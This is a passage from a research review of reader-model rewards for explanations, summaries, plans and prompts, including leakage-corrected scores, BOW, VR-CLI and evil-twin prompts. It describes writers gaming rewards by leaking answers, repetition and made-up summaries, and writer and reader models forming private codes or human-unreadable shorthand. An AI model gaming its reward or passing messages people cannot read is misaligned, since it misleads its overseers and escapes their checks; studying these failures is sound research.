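In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to make the evaluating model ignore leaks. They first trained a small model to guess the answer from the rationale alone, then found the words it relied on most. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these words are probably shortcuts. A second model rewrote those words to suit each possible answer, without changing which answer was marked correct. They then trained the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changed between them. The RORA score is the evaluator's log-probability for the answer minus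 that of a model that sees only the question.

One of their examples is a true-or-false question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A rationale that only restates the label reads "The answer is True." The table gives the average score for each kind of rationale across the whole dataset, StrategyQA. The scales differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

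| Measure | Facts | Facts, then the answer | Question and answer as a statement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, uncorrected | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Without a correction, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the facts. If the scores use natural logarithms, as seems likely, an evenly balanced true-or-false question has 0.693 units of uncertainty, and the bare answer removes almost all of it. LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks, because one of its two groups is empty. REV also ranks the bare answer above the facts here. Its baseline statement already reveals most of the information about the answer, so the facts add little. Only RORA ranks the facts above the bare answer, and adding the answer to the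 facts barely raises its score.

REV did better on multiple-choice questions, where human rationales scored 0.284 and bare answers scored −0.010. But Jiang and colleagues found that a rationale that only repeats the question scored 0.436, higher than any REV score in their main comparisons.

Human raters also scored rationales that four language models wrote for 229 questions. For individual rationales, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.37 for RORA and 0.03 for REV. Even the uncorrected gain ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did, so the correction matters mainly when rationales differ in how much they leak. The raters were told to ignore whether a rationale was factually true, and RORA doesn't measure truth either.

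### Does the explanation favour one answer over the other?

An explanation can fail without leaking if it would fit the opposite answer equally well. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example in which GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is genuine and then why it is fake. Both explanations point to its positive language. To detect such cases, they use a quantity called the weight of evidence:

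weight of evidence = log [M(a | q, e) / M(not a | q, e)] − log [M(a | q) / M(not a | q)]

M is the model's probability, q is the question, a is the model's prediction and e is the explanation. The formula equals the information gain on the prediction minus the information gain on its opposite. If an explanation raises the prediction's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the two gains are 0.68 and −1.32 bits, so the weight of evidence is 2 bits.

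Zhao and Daumé tested three models that they had fine-tuned to detect fake hotel and product reviews. The weight of evidence was negative for 61.7% of Yi-1.5's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 85.6% of Mistral's. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent. However, an explanation with a negative score doesn't always support the other side. If the model's confidence falls from 99.9% to 99%, the score is −3.3 bits, although the model is still almost certain. These models had learned to classify reviews from prompts without explanations, so an inserted explanation might lower their confidence just because it is unfamiliar.

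The researchers then used the score to train the models that wrote the explanations. They sampled 80 explanations for each review and prediction, ranked them by score, and paired some of the best with some of the worst. They trained each model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which made it more likely to produce explanations like the higher-scoring ones. The average score rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points for all three models on both datasets, though it stayed negative in three of the six cases.

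Leakage may explain part of this rise. The writer is given the prediction it must explain, and the score does not penalise stating it. In the paper's main example, the explanation from before preference training starts with its reasons and scores −2.7, while the one from after training starts with the statement that the review is truthful and scores 2.0.

A second test avoids this problem. Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned student models on 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's verdicts and explanations. The students then had to predict that model's verdicts on new reviews without explanations. Students trained on the preference-trained explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than students trained on the earlier ones. Restating the verdict in an explanation couldn't have helped much, because every student already had the verdict in its training data. As in Cetin and colleagues' work, all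 the learners were models.

### Comparing the defences

Penalising improbable steps is the most practical defence during training. It scores each explanation separately, and in the experiments of Cetin and colleagues it stopped the copying. But it only discourages leakage. A writer that has seen the answer can still leak it through a lucky guess with little penalty. If the reader assigns a probability of one half to each of 381 and 391, writing "try 391" adds a penalty of only 1 bit at one token, and the check that follows may add almost nothing. The result looks like real trial and error, but it can't teach a student which number to try first.

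Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that deleting the words that leak an answer can fail to hide it, because a model can exploit the gaps. In English, for example, a gap before a main verb, together with the verb's form, can reveal that the missing word was a negation. They therefore rewrite the leaking words instead. Their evaluator also must be trained on a dataset of rationales, so anyone using it as a reward would probably have to retrain it as the writer's output changed.

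The last step of a mathematical explanation is usually the answer. For grade-school word problems, *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) therefore showed the student only the first step of each explanation. This prevents the most obvious leak of the answer, but it tests only a hint, not the full explanation.

Testing on new problems is the most reliable way to catch copying, because the answer to one problem rarely helps with the next. Saha and colleagues put worked examples with explanations in a student's prompt and found that the student did better on new problems that came without explanations. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains a tutor that holds a private draft of the solution, instead measures success on the problem under discussion. Its reward is the student's success rate with the tutoring dialogue in context minus the success rate without it. On its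 own, this reward would also encourage the tutor to give away the answer.

Rewarding explanations for how well students do on new problems takes a lot of compute. Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned 16 students to compare 16 sets of explanations, and a trainer can't do that for every sampled text. The result also applies to a whole set, so it doesn't show which explanations helped. It also doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true. Cetin and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the structure of reasoning traces may matter more to students than their correctness. If so, a false explanation in a useful format could still score well. They used the penalty during training and tested on new problems afterwards. The writer that copied would probably have ranked first of the three if judged only by the reader's log-probability of the solution.

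## Training with a separate frozen reader when the writer cannot see the answer

Some methods pair a writer that hasn't seen the target with a frozen reader, so any rise in the score on the same examples must come from the writer's text. BOW (Shen et al.) uses this setup to train a model to describe the words that could come next in a passage. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses it to train a model to plan the next chapter of a novel.

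The two methods give the reader different inputs. In BOW, the reader gets only the writer's text, so the writer is rewarded for passing on information from its own input. In the chapter-planning method, the reader gets the same story information as the writer, so a plan is rewarded only for adding what the reader did not infer from that information.

### Making the text carry the evidence

The passage about Mary, who works in a hospital, fits both "doctor" and "nurse", but the Qwen model that Shen and colleagues started from already gave "nurse" a higher probability. If the reward depends only on how well a text supports the word that actually came next, a text arguing that Mary must be a nurse scores well whenever that word is "nurse". Training can then teach the writer to argue confidently for a word it initially rated only slightly more likely. The researchers wanted the writer to describe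 the whole range of plausible words instead.

The passage is hidden from the reader so that the score depends on the writer's description. A short proof supports this choice by showing that an ideal reader with access to the passage would give every text the same reward, leaving the writer nothing to learn from. The proof doesn't cover real readers, which make errors that a text can correct even when they have the passage.

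The writer is prompted to give a self-contained description of the set of possible next words, and to list them only when there are few. The reader, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, receives this description and an instruction to predict the next word. The core reward is the probability the reader assigns to the first token of the actual next word.

Before reading that probability, the program flattens the reader's distribution by taking the fifth root of every probability and rescaling them to sum to 1. A word that was 32 times as likely as another is then only twice as likely, so a description that leaves the right word in second or third place still gets a fair amount of the reward. The program keeps only the 100 most likely tokens, and a description gets no reward if the right word isn't among them.

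### Discouraging early commitment

The core reward encourages overstatement, even when the passage is hidden. It uses the probability itself instead of the logarithm, so it is highest on average when the reader puts all its probability on the most likely word. Suppose the next word is "nurse" 40% of the time and "doctor" 30% of the time. A text that moves 0.2 of the reader's probability from "doctor" to "nurse" raises the expected reward by 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.02. Such a shift raises the expected reward however small the lead of "nurse" over "doctor" is. A log-probability reward wouldn't have this problem.

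Shen and colleagues noticed that some texts listed only a few candidates, or wrapped one favourite answer in longer prose. Their full method therefore subtracts a penalty, which they call a breadth regulariser:

reward = q(target | text) − α × Σ |q(word | text) − q(word | context)|

The sum runs over the possible next words and compares the reader's predictions from the text alone with its predictions from the passage alone, and α is 0.1. In the example, moving 0.2 of probability changes two words by 0.2 each, so the penalty is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This is larger than the benefit of 0.02, so the writer does better by not committing to either word. If the true probabilities were 60% and 10%, the benefit would be 0.10, and the writer would still do better by committing. In general, starting from the reader's own predictions, this penalty prevents a shift between two words when their true probabilities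 differ by less than 0.2.

The penalty compares the text with the same reader's prediction from the passage. If that reader is biased towards "nurse", keeping the text close to its prediction preserves the bias. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty alone doesn't guarantee unbiased texts.

### BOW against an information-gain reward

The training data was about 45,000 positions in narrative prose where GPT-4.1 mini judged that the next word takes some reasoning to predict, unlike "of" after "a pair". Choosing positions at random instead lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.3 points for a Qwen writer and 1.1 points for a Llama writer.

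Shen and colleagues compared BOW with two other rewards at the same positions. One was a right/wrong reward for naming the next word, and the other was a simplified version of Hatamizadeh and colleagues' information-gain reward, in which the reader is a frozen copy of the starting model and sees the passage. The table gives percentages. The first column is the average accuracy on ten reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores where the researchers don't state the average. The second is the share of correct responses on SharedRef, a test in which an expression could refer to more than one thing. The third is the share of definitions that gave only one meaning for a word with several, so lower is better.

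| Writer and reward | Ten benchmarks | Ambiguous references | Only one meaning given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 69.7 | 36.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, right/wrong | 66.4 | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, information gain | 69.6 | 15.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen, BOW core reward | 69.7 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen, BOW with penalty | 70.8 | 78.9 | 31.9 |
| Llama, untrained | 67.1 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama, right/wrong | 61.5 | 13.7 | 25.0 |
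| Llama, information gain | 66.9 | 15.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama, BOW core reward | 68.2 | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama, BOW with penalty | 67.4 | 29.1 | 7.4 |

On the general benchmarks, BOW scored 0.1 to 1.3 points higher than the information-gain reward. More than half of the Qwen writer's improvement over its untrained version came from one benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution. The ten averages mainly show that BOW did not make the writers worse, whereas the right/wrong reward lowered the Llama writer's score by almost six points.

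The methods differ much more clearly on the ambiguity tests. Information-gain training cut the Qwen writer's score on ambiguous references by more than half and made it more likely to give only one meaning of a word. Shen and colleagues predicted this premature commitment, but the Llama writer hardly changed under the same reward, so the prediction held for one of the two models.

Hiding the passage can't be the whole explanation for BOW's results. On ambiguous references, the Qwen writer trained with the core reward scored lower than the one trained with the right/wrong reward, even though only the core-reward writer had a text-only reader. Fine-tuning Qwen on short thoughts written by GPT-4o reached 66.5%. Adding the breadth penalty to the core reward raised the score by 28 points, the largest step in the comparison. The information-gain baseline also differed from BOW in using the logarithm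 and, for Qwen, a different reader, so a direct test would need a version of BOW that changes only whether the reader sees the passage.

### Other readers and human judges

Shen and colleagues chose Llama as the reader because it spreads its probability more widely than Qwen does. Given a description of drinks that a dehydrated marathon runner might pick up at an aid station, Qwen gave "water" a probability of 99.95%, while Llama gave it 76%. They then trained new Qwen writers with the core reward and different readers. A Qwen reader raised the average on the ten benchmarks by 0.9 points, and a Llama reader with 1 billion parameters raised it by 0.3. Keeping the original reader but flattening less raised it by 1.2.

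All three alternatives did at least as well as the default, so the method doesn't depend on one particular reader. But changing the reader changed accuracy by as much as BOW's leads over the information-gain reward. The researchers also trained a new writer for each reader and tested only general accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether text written for one reader would help another, or whether a sharper reader would bring back the commitment to a single word.

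One test measured whether broad descriptions were still informative by turning five benchmarks into multiple-choice questions about the next word. The frozen reader had to choose from the description alone. Descriptions from the Llama writer trained with the penalty raised accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 8 points, compared with those from the untrained writer. The Qwen writer's descriptions raised it on three and lowered it by less than a point on the other two. The same reader had also provided the reward in training.

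Human annotators compared four texts for each of 150 passages. GPT-4.5 had selected passages where several next words seem plausible at first but careful reading narrows them down. The texts appeared in random order, and the annotators did not know which Qwen model had written each one. They chose the text that gave the most comprehensive, neutral and self-contained account of the possible next words, and the text that best matched the word they expected. They could choose ties, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

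| Writer | Most comprehensive (%) | Best match to expected word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48 | 69 |
| Right/wrong reward | 25 | 67 |
| BOW core reward | 52 | 81 |
| BOW with penalty | 83 | 41 |

The first question describes the style that the prompt and the penalty encourage, so the 83% is evidence that training produced that style, not that people find it useful. The second question comes closer to measuring usefulness, and on that question the penalty halved the preference rate.

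One example breaks off at "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the". The untrained writer suggests "window" or "curtains". The writer trained with the penalty mentions windows, curtains and tents, but concludes that the next word probably relates to weather, outdoor activities, rolling things up, the setting or the speaker's surroundings. This conclusion covers more possibilities but tells a person less. The study left out the writer trained on information gain, so it provides no human comparison between the two kinds of reader.

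### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata call their reward Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement, or VR-CLI. The writer gets a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on three main characters, the full previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons and then writes a detailed plan. The reader is a frozen copy of the writer from before training. It gets the same material plus the plan, and the target is the novelist's own next chapter.

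The synopsis is about 7% as long as the chapter. It tells both models roughly what happens, so a plan can help only by predicting how the chapter unfolds. The score is the percentage by which the plan lowers the reader's perplexity (PPL):

improvement = 100 × [1 − PPL(chapter | story, plan) / PPL(chapter | story)]

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits, so the percentage improvement in perplexity is the information gain per token on a different scale. A 1% improvement corresponds to 0.0145 bits per token, or about 36 bits over a training-set chapter of average length (about 2,450 tokens). Measuring the gain per token avoids the vanishing rewards that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found with long targets.

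The training program converts the improvement into one of four rewards:

| Improvement in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to below 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to below 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

These steps make the baseline affect training, which it does not do under a plain information gain. Every harmful plan gets zero, so if all 16 plans sampled for a chapter are harmful, the reward favours none of them. The cap at 2% also removes any benefit from pushing the score past it, which limits what the writer can gain from a quirk of the reader.

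The generous reward for a tiny improvement was necessary early on because good plans were rare. Before training, the average plan made the reader's predictions 0.06% worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw the same initial harm from thoughts before long answers, and in their experiments the thoughts shrank to a few words.

VR-CLI's plans became more useful instead, probably because its reader never trains on the chapters, whereas the reader of Kwiatkowski and colleagues also learned from the reference answers. A frozen reader keeps making the same errors, so the reward can keep favoring plans that correct them. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the stepped reward, so this explanation remains untested.

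### What readers of the chapters preferred

Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published from 2024 onwards so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the novels and kept four for testing. The frozen reader then wrote new chapters from the trained writer's plans. People who work in creative writing compared these chapters with others that the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote without a plan, with plans from the untrained writer, or after fine-tuning on the training chapters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the chapter based on the trained writer's plan.

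| Judged on | Against no plan | Against untrained plans | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 | 89.5 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 | 89.5 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| Development | 52.9 | 66.7 | 89.5 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 | 88.9 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 | 90.0 |

Trained plans improved creativity and language much more than plot or characters, which is surprising for a plan. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline because it had overfitted and wrote very repetitive chapters.

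The comparison with untrained plans matters most because it isolates the effect of the reward, but it is also one of the least certain. Each comparison covered 20 pairs of chapters, with one judgment per pair. The overall figure of 64.7% against untrained plans matches 11 wins in 17 decided pairs, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The result against no plan matches 13 wins in 17, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20.

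Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated loosely with the human preferences (rank correlation 0.33). With a 3-billion-parameter model, the benefit was smaller, and the annotators preferred chapters based on the untrained model's plans on creativity and language. In early tests, they nearly always preferred the novelist's own chapter to anything a model had written, so Gurung and Lapata left the originals out of the comparison.

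They report that people's preference for trained plans was stronger in science fiction and fantasy. The improvement in perplexity also varied by genre:

| Genre | Untrained plans (%) | Trained plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Historical | −0.33 | 0.60 |

Training added almost as much for historical fiction (0.93 points) as for science fiction (1.00), but before training, the plans for historical fiction made prediction worse. With only four test novels, differences between genres could easily be due to the individual books.

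The annotators judged the chapters, not the plans. Their preferences show that the plans helped the reader model write chapters people liked better, but such plans could still be of little use to a human novelist.

### An early example from summarisation

Training a writer against a frozen reader predates the current interest in reasoning. In *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021), GPT-2 learned to summarise news articles without seeing any example summaries. This writer saw the whole article, including the words the reader had to predict. A length limit of 10, 24 or about 45 words, depending on the run, kept it from copying everything.

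The training program picks the 15 words that are most characteristic of an article compared with other news, and blanks out every occurrence of them. A version of BERT then fills in the blanks using the summary. The coverage score is BERT's accuracy with the summary minus its accuracy with an empty one, which averaged 33%. Like BLANC, the score counts correct guesses instead of measuring loss. Laban and colleagues froze the reader because they feared that a writer and reader trained together could learn to cheat.

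Coverage alone gives no reason to write proper English, since the blanks are nearly all names and topic words. The researchers therefore added a fluency score, based on the probability that another frozen GPT-2 gave the summary:

reward = 5 × coverage + fluency

The writer still learned shortcuts. It repeated phrases and kept writing until the length limit cut it off mid-sentence. It also filled in an all-purpose pattern, "X talks with Y about the Z", with names from each article, whether or not the result was true. Each of these shortcuts lowered the reader's error or at least didn't raise it.

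Laban and colleagues subtracted 2 points from the reward whenever a program detected one of three faults: a repeated run of three words, a missing end marker, or a word that appeared in the same position in more than half of the latest 100 summaries. A good summary earned about 2 points from coverage, so the faults became rare, and each appeared in only 2% to 5% of the final models' summaries.

The checks caught only faults that the researchers had already noticed. For an article reporting that Chile's president had cancelled two summits, a seven-word summary saying that he had cancelled one of them scored 0.22. A longer summary, which began "Pinera said Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit", made no sense but contained more of the missing words and scored 0.33.

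On a standard set of news articles, the trained writer scored higher than people on coverage, its own measure, and wrote shorter summaries. Its summaries averaged 0.404 and 47 words, compared with 0.392 and 58.5 words for human-written ones. But when the first author checked 200 of its summaries without knowing which system had written them, 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly formed sentence. A supervised system that mostly copied from the article had rates of 11% and 7%, respectively, on the same two errors. The trained writer rephrased more than that system, copying passages that averaged 7.8 words, compared with 25.2 for the supervised system and 4.2 for human-written summaries.

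### What each kind of reader selects for

The summary reader lacked only keywords, so the writer learned to supply them. What the writer learns to supply also depends on what the reader lacks when the reader has none of the context or all of it.

Suppose a reader with no information gives the next word a probability of 1/1,024. A text that restates the passage raises this to 1/2, and a text that also draws a correct inference raises it to 3/4. For a reader that sees only the text, the restatement gains 9 bits and the inference another 0.58. A reader that also sees the passage starts at 1/2, so the restatement gains nothing and the inference still gains 0.58. With the text-only reader, omitting information from the passage can therefore lower the reward far more than omitting the inference. Once every sampled text restates the passage equally well, their rewards differ only because of the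 inference, and both readers rank the texts the same way.

A writer can also earn reward from a text-only reader by quoting the passage. In the examples that Shen and colleagues print, the writer trained with the penalty begins by quoting the whole passage, so the reader can predict from the quotation and ignore the reasoning that follows. Shen and colleagues explicitly allow restatement and claim only that any evidence must pass through the text. Their training passages were longer than these one-sentence examples, so full quotation may have been less common in training. A limit on the length of the writer's text would make full quotation harder.

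*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) sets such a limit and provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The researchers trained one model to answer from its own chain of thought with the question removed, and a second in the same way with the question still visible. The reader shares the writer's weights, so it isn't frozen, and only the baseline stays fixed. Average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 19.2% to 66.6% with the question removed and to 70.2% with it visible. Corrupting the reasoning usually hurt the model without the question more, partly because the other model could fall back on the question. As training raised Llama's reward on grade-school math problems, its reasoning also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and the much weaker GPT-2. This is stronger evidence that the reasoning carries ordinary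 meaning, since GPT-2 is unlikely to decode a private code. Viteri and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

Most of the 3.6-point difference in accuracy comes from MMLU, where the model scored 55.5% without the question and 68.7% with it. Its reasoning there had at most 150 tokens and had to include everything needed to pick the right option. A self-contained text uses some of its tokens on information that a reader with the question already has.

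The right reader model therefore depends on who will use the text. A summary is often for someone who won't open the document, which matches a reader model that sees only the summary. A hint or an explanation is usually for someone with the problem in front of them, which matches a reader model that also sees the context. With that reader, the writer earns no reward for repeating the context, but also none for stating a fact that the model can already infer and a person might miss.

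## What optimisation finds when only the reader's loss counts

Most of the writers in these experiments produced recognisable English, but the information-gain formula doesn't require it. Their fluency came from the language models they started as, and from penalties for moving away from those models. When researchers instead search for the text that most improves a model's predictions, they often find strings that look like nonsense to people.

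### Searching for the best prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt and sampled 100 responses to it from Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then searched for another prompt, p, that made the same responses as likely as possible:

score(p) = Σ log q(response | p)

The sum runs over the 100 responses. This is a log-probability reward with a frozen reader, where the prompt replaces the writer's text and the responses are the targets. There is no writer model. In the most successful version, a search program starts from a draft by GPT-4, uses the reader's gradients to find promising single-token replacements, and keeps those that raise the score.

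One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." Given the responses, GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". This string imitated the original much better, with a KL divergence from the original prompt's responses of 3.7, compared with 19.4 for GPT-4's question. Over 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time.

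The search produced nonsense even though the original prompts, which were readable, scored better every time. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are English. A search guided only by the score has no built-in preference for the few that are.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same result. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for frozen models. For classification, the reward was the probability of the right label minus that of the most likely wrong label, with a large multiplier when the model got the example right. They avoided using the right label's probability alone because a prompt can raise it by pushing the model towards one label regardless of the input.

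The five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. In a second task, rewriting sentences to change their sentiment, one learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Limiting the network to fluent prompts cut the prompts' perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but it also lowered the score for preserving the sentence's content from 72.1 to 52.4.

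The models in these two studies are old, but a newer model shows the same effect. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) gave a search program the answers to factual questions and had it look for ten-token prompts that made Llama-3.2-1B produce them. When the search scored prompts only by the answer's probability, many of the prompts made the answer much more likely than the real question did. The model also assigned these prompts extremely low probability as text.

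### Transfer to other models

Such strings often work on models other than the one used in the search, so a second model may not expose them. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of their strings to 14 models and had GPT-4 rate how well the responses answered the original prompts. Vicuna, the model used in the search, got the top rating for 71 of the strings, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

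Ordinary words explain some of this. The string about soil still contains "aerate soil", so a person could guess the topic. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites an earlier finding that the machine-made prompts that transfer best contain a larger share of English words. But the odd tokens also matter, since replacing one token of an evil twin generally changed the model's output more than replacing one token of the original prompt.

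Melamed and colleagues found that strings from larger models transfer well to smaller ones, while strings from smaller models transfer less well to larger ones. Deng and colleagues reported the opposite, but they compared raw accuracies, and small models score lower with any prompt. On a sentiment test, the smallest RoBERTa model scored 78.5% with its own two-token prompts and 76.8% with the largest model's, a loss of 1.7 points. The largest scored 90.7% with its own prompts and 77.2% with the smallest model's, a loss of 13.5 points. The losses for this pair fit Melamed and colleagues' finding, though results for other pairs of sizes are mixed.

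Later work makes it harder to treat transfer between models as a sign of readability. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for noisy-looking strings that several models can translate back into the original text. When a wide range of models answered questions about these strings, they reached 82.0% of their accuracy with the original text on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of math problems.

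Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had models compress documents into a dense shorthand of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages, then tested both people and current models on it. Llama-3-8B's perplexity was 9.6 on the original documents and 176.6 on the shorthand. University students answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly from the shorthand than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy remained high. The study used no reward, so its results show what models can read but not what training would produce.

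Models could also read each other's shorthand. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on 214 questions:

| Reader | Original text | DeepSeek's shorthand | Gemini's | GPT-5.4's | Kimi's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT | 94.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 70.6 |

DeepSeek and Gemini both did better with GPT-5.4's shorthand than with their own, so models other than the writer can understand it. GPT-5.4 also compressed least in a separate test, so its versions may have kept more of the content. Either way, text can pass from one company's model to another's with little of its meaning lost and still be hard for people to read. Models learn from overlapping data, and a second model may share the abilities and quirks that let the first understand the text.

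### When writer and reader train together

A truly private code can develop if the reader model learns along with the writer. Suppose the target is "doctor" half the time and "nurse" the other half. The writer knows the target and can send the word "red" or "blue". At first, neither word changes the reader's prediction. By chance, the writer sends "blue" for 55% of nurses and 45% of doctors.

A reader in training learns this pattern and gives "nurse" a probability of 55% after "blue" and 45% after "red". When the target is "nurse", "blue" now earns the writer 0.29 bits more than "red", so training makes "blue" more common for nurses. Once the writer uses it for 80% of nurses and 20% of doctors, and the reader has learned these frequencies, the advantage is 2 bits. Each model's adjustment strengthens the other's until "blue" always means "nurse". The gain is then a full bit, even though an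 outsider would learn nothing about nursing from the word.

This can happen gradually, as ordinary words lose their usual meanings, which researchers call language drift or semantic drift. Drift can also occur when one network both writes and reads, as in the methods that train a model's own thoughts.

Freezing the reader stops this feedback. "Blue" leaves a frozen reader at 50% however often the writer uses it, so no convention can form. But if an accident in its training data leads the frozen reader to give "nurse" 60% after "blue", the writer gains 0.26 bits by saying "blue" whenever the target is "nurse". The gain persists because the reader never learns to ignore the word. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman in which drift occurred this way, through statistical anomalies in a fixed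 listener.

Stöpler and colleagues trained a small writer model to summarise passages for a frozen reader model, which answered a question using only the summary. The reward was the word overlap between the reader's answer and the correct one, which is related to information gain but doesn't measure loss. With no other term in the reward, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of it, and became more similar to the passage.

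A penalty on length produced a different fault: telegraphic summaries, with fewer function words such as "the" and "of". The frozen reader barely needed those words. In a separate test, its performance fell only slightly when the researchers deleted all such common words from the original passages. A length limit is an obvious defence against copying, but it rewards a writer for leaving out anything the reader model doesn't need, even if a person may need it.

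### Rewarding the likelihood of the writer's own text

One way to discourage nonsense is to reward text that a language model considers likely. That reward has a failure of its own, which Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, call likelihood inflation. They were training models to obey constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The models learned to meet the constraints without properly answering the request. The researchers reasoned that a real answer should be likely given the request alone, so they tried adding a bonus:

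reward = constraint score + 0.1 × exp(mean log-likelihood of the response)

A frozen copy of the starting model computes the likelihood, and a response gets the bonus only if it meets at least one constraint. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality from 1 to 10.

| Training reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Mean log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
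|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Constraints plus bonus within limits | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, the model wrote long, repetitive responses. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. The constraint reward alone had already lowered quality to 2.16, so the bonus isn't responsible for the whole drop to 1.91. But the bonus clearly replaced short, unlikely responses with long, predictable ones.

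Repetition raises the bonus because the likelihood is averaged over tokens. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a mean log-likelihood of −1.5, and each repeated token has a log-likelihood of −0.1 because the model predicts that the repetition will continue. Writing the sentence ten times raises the mean to −0.24. The bonus is small, about 0.02 at the starting likelihood and 0.05 at the final one. But if every response in a group meets the constraints, only their bonuses differ, and GRPO, which Yoon and colleagues used, often magnifies small differences.

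Information gain on a separate target doesn't have this weakness. The writer can't change the target, so dull text gets no reward unless it helps the reader predict that target. Likelihood inflation becomes a risk when the writer also produces the target, or when a trainer tries to keep the writer's text fluent by adding its likelihood to the reward.

### Keeping the text close to ordinary language

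Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that nonsense prompts come from leaving out half of Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given a question doesn't depend on how plausible the question is as text. Their objective adds that second part:

loss = −log q(answer | prompt) − log q(prompt)

Even with the extra term, two search methods that started from random tokens produced prompts that were noticeably less fluent than real questions, though they made the answers about as likely. A sampling method produced the prompts closest to real questions in fluency, but they made the answers slightly less likely. The method starts with a question from a model that the researchers had trained to write backwards from an answer, then proposes small edits and accepts or rejects each according to the combined probability. A trained writer has a similar advantage over a search from random tokens, because it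 starts from a fluent language model.

This objective sums the log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens instead of averaging them, so repeating a sentence can never improve it. But it favours short text, and the balance between fluency and the target's loss depends on the target's length. If a nonsense prompt lowers the loss by 0.1 bits on every token of a 500-token target, it gains 50 bits, enough to offset ten tokens that are each 5 bits less likely than ordinary wording. Anyone training with long targets would therefore have to weight the fluency term more heavily or average the target's loss.

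Fluency terms did reduce nonsense in other experiments. With a fluency penalty, Melamed and colleagues' strings had fewer strange tokens and still beat GPT-4's guesses 81% of the time, but they lost to the unpenalised strings in 70% of comparisons. Removing about 15,000 uncommon tokens from the vocabulary reduced the number of special characters without significantly changing the score. In Stöpler and colleagues' summarisation game, a penalty based on how improbable the summary was under the reader model largely prevented the telegraphic style that a length penalty produced.

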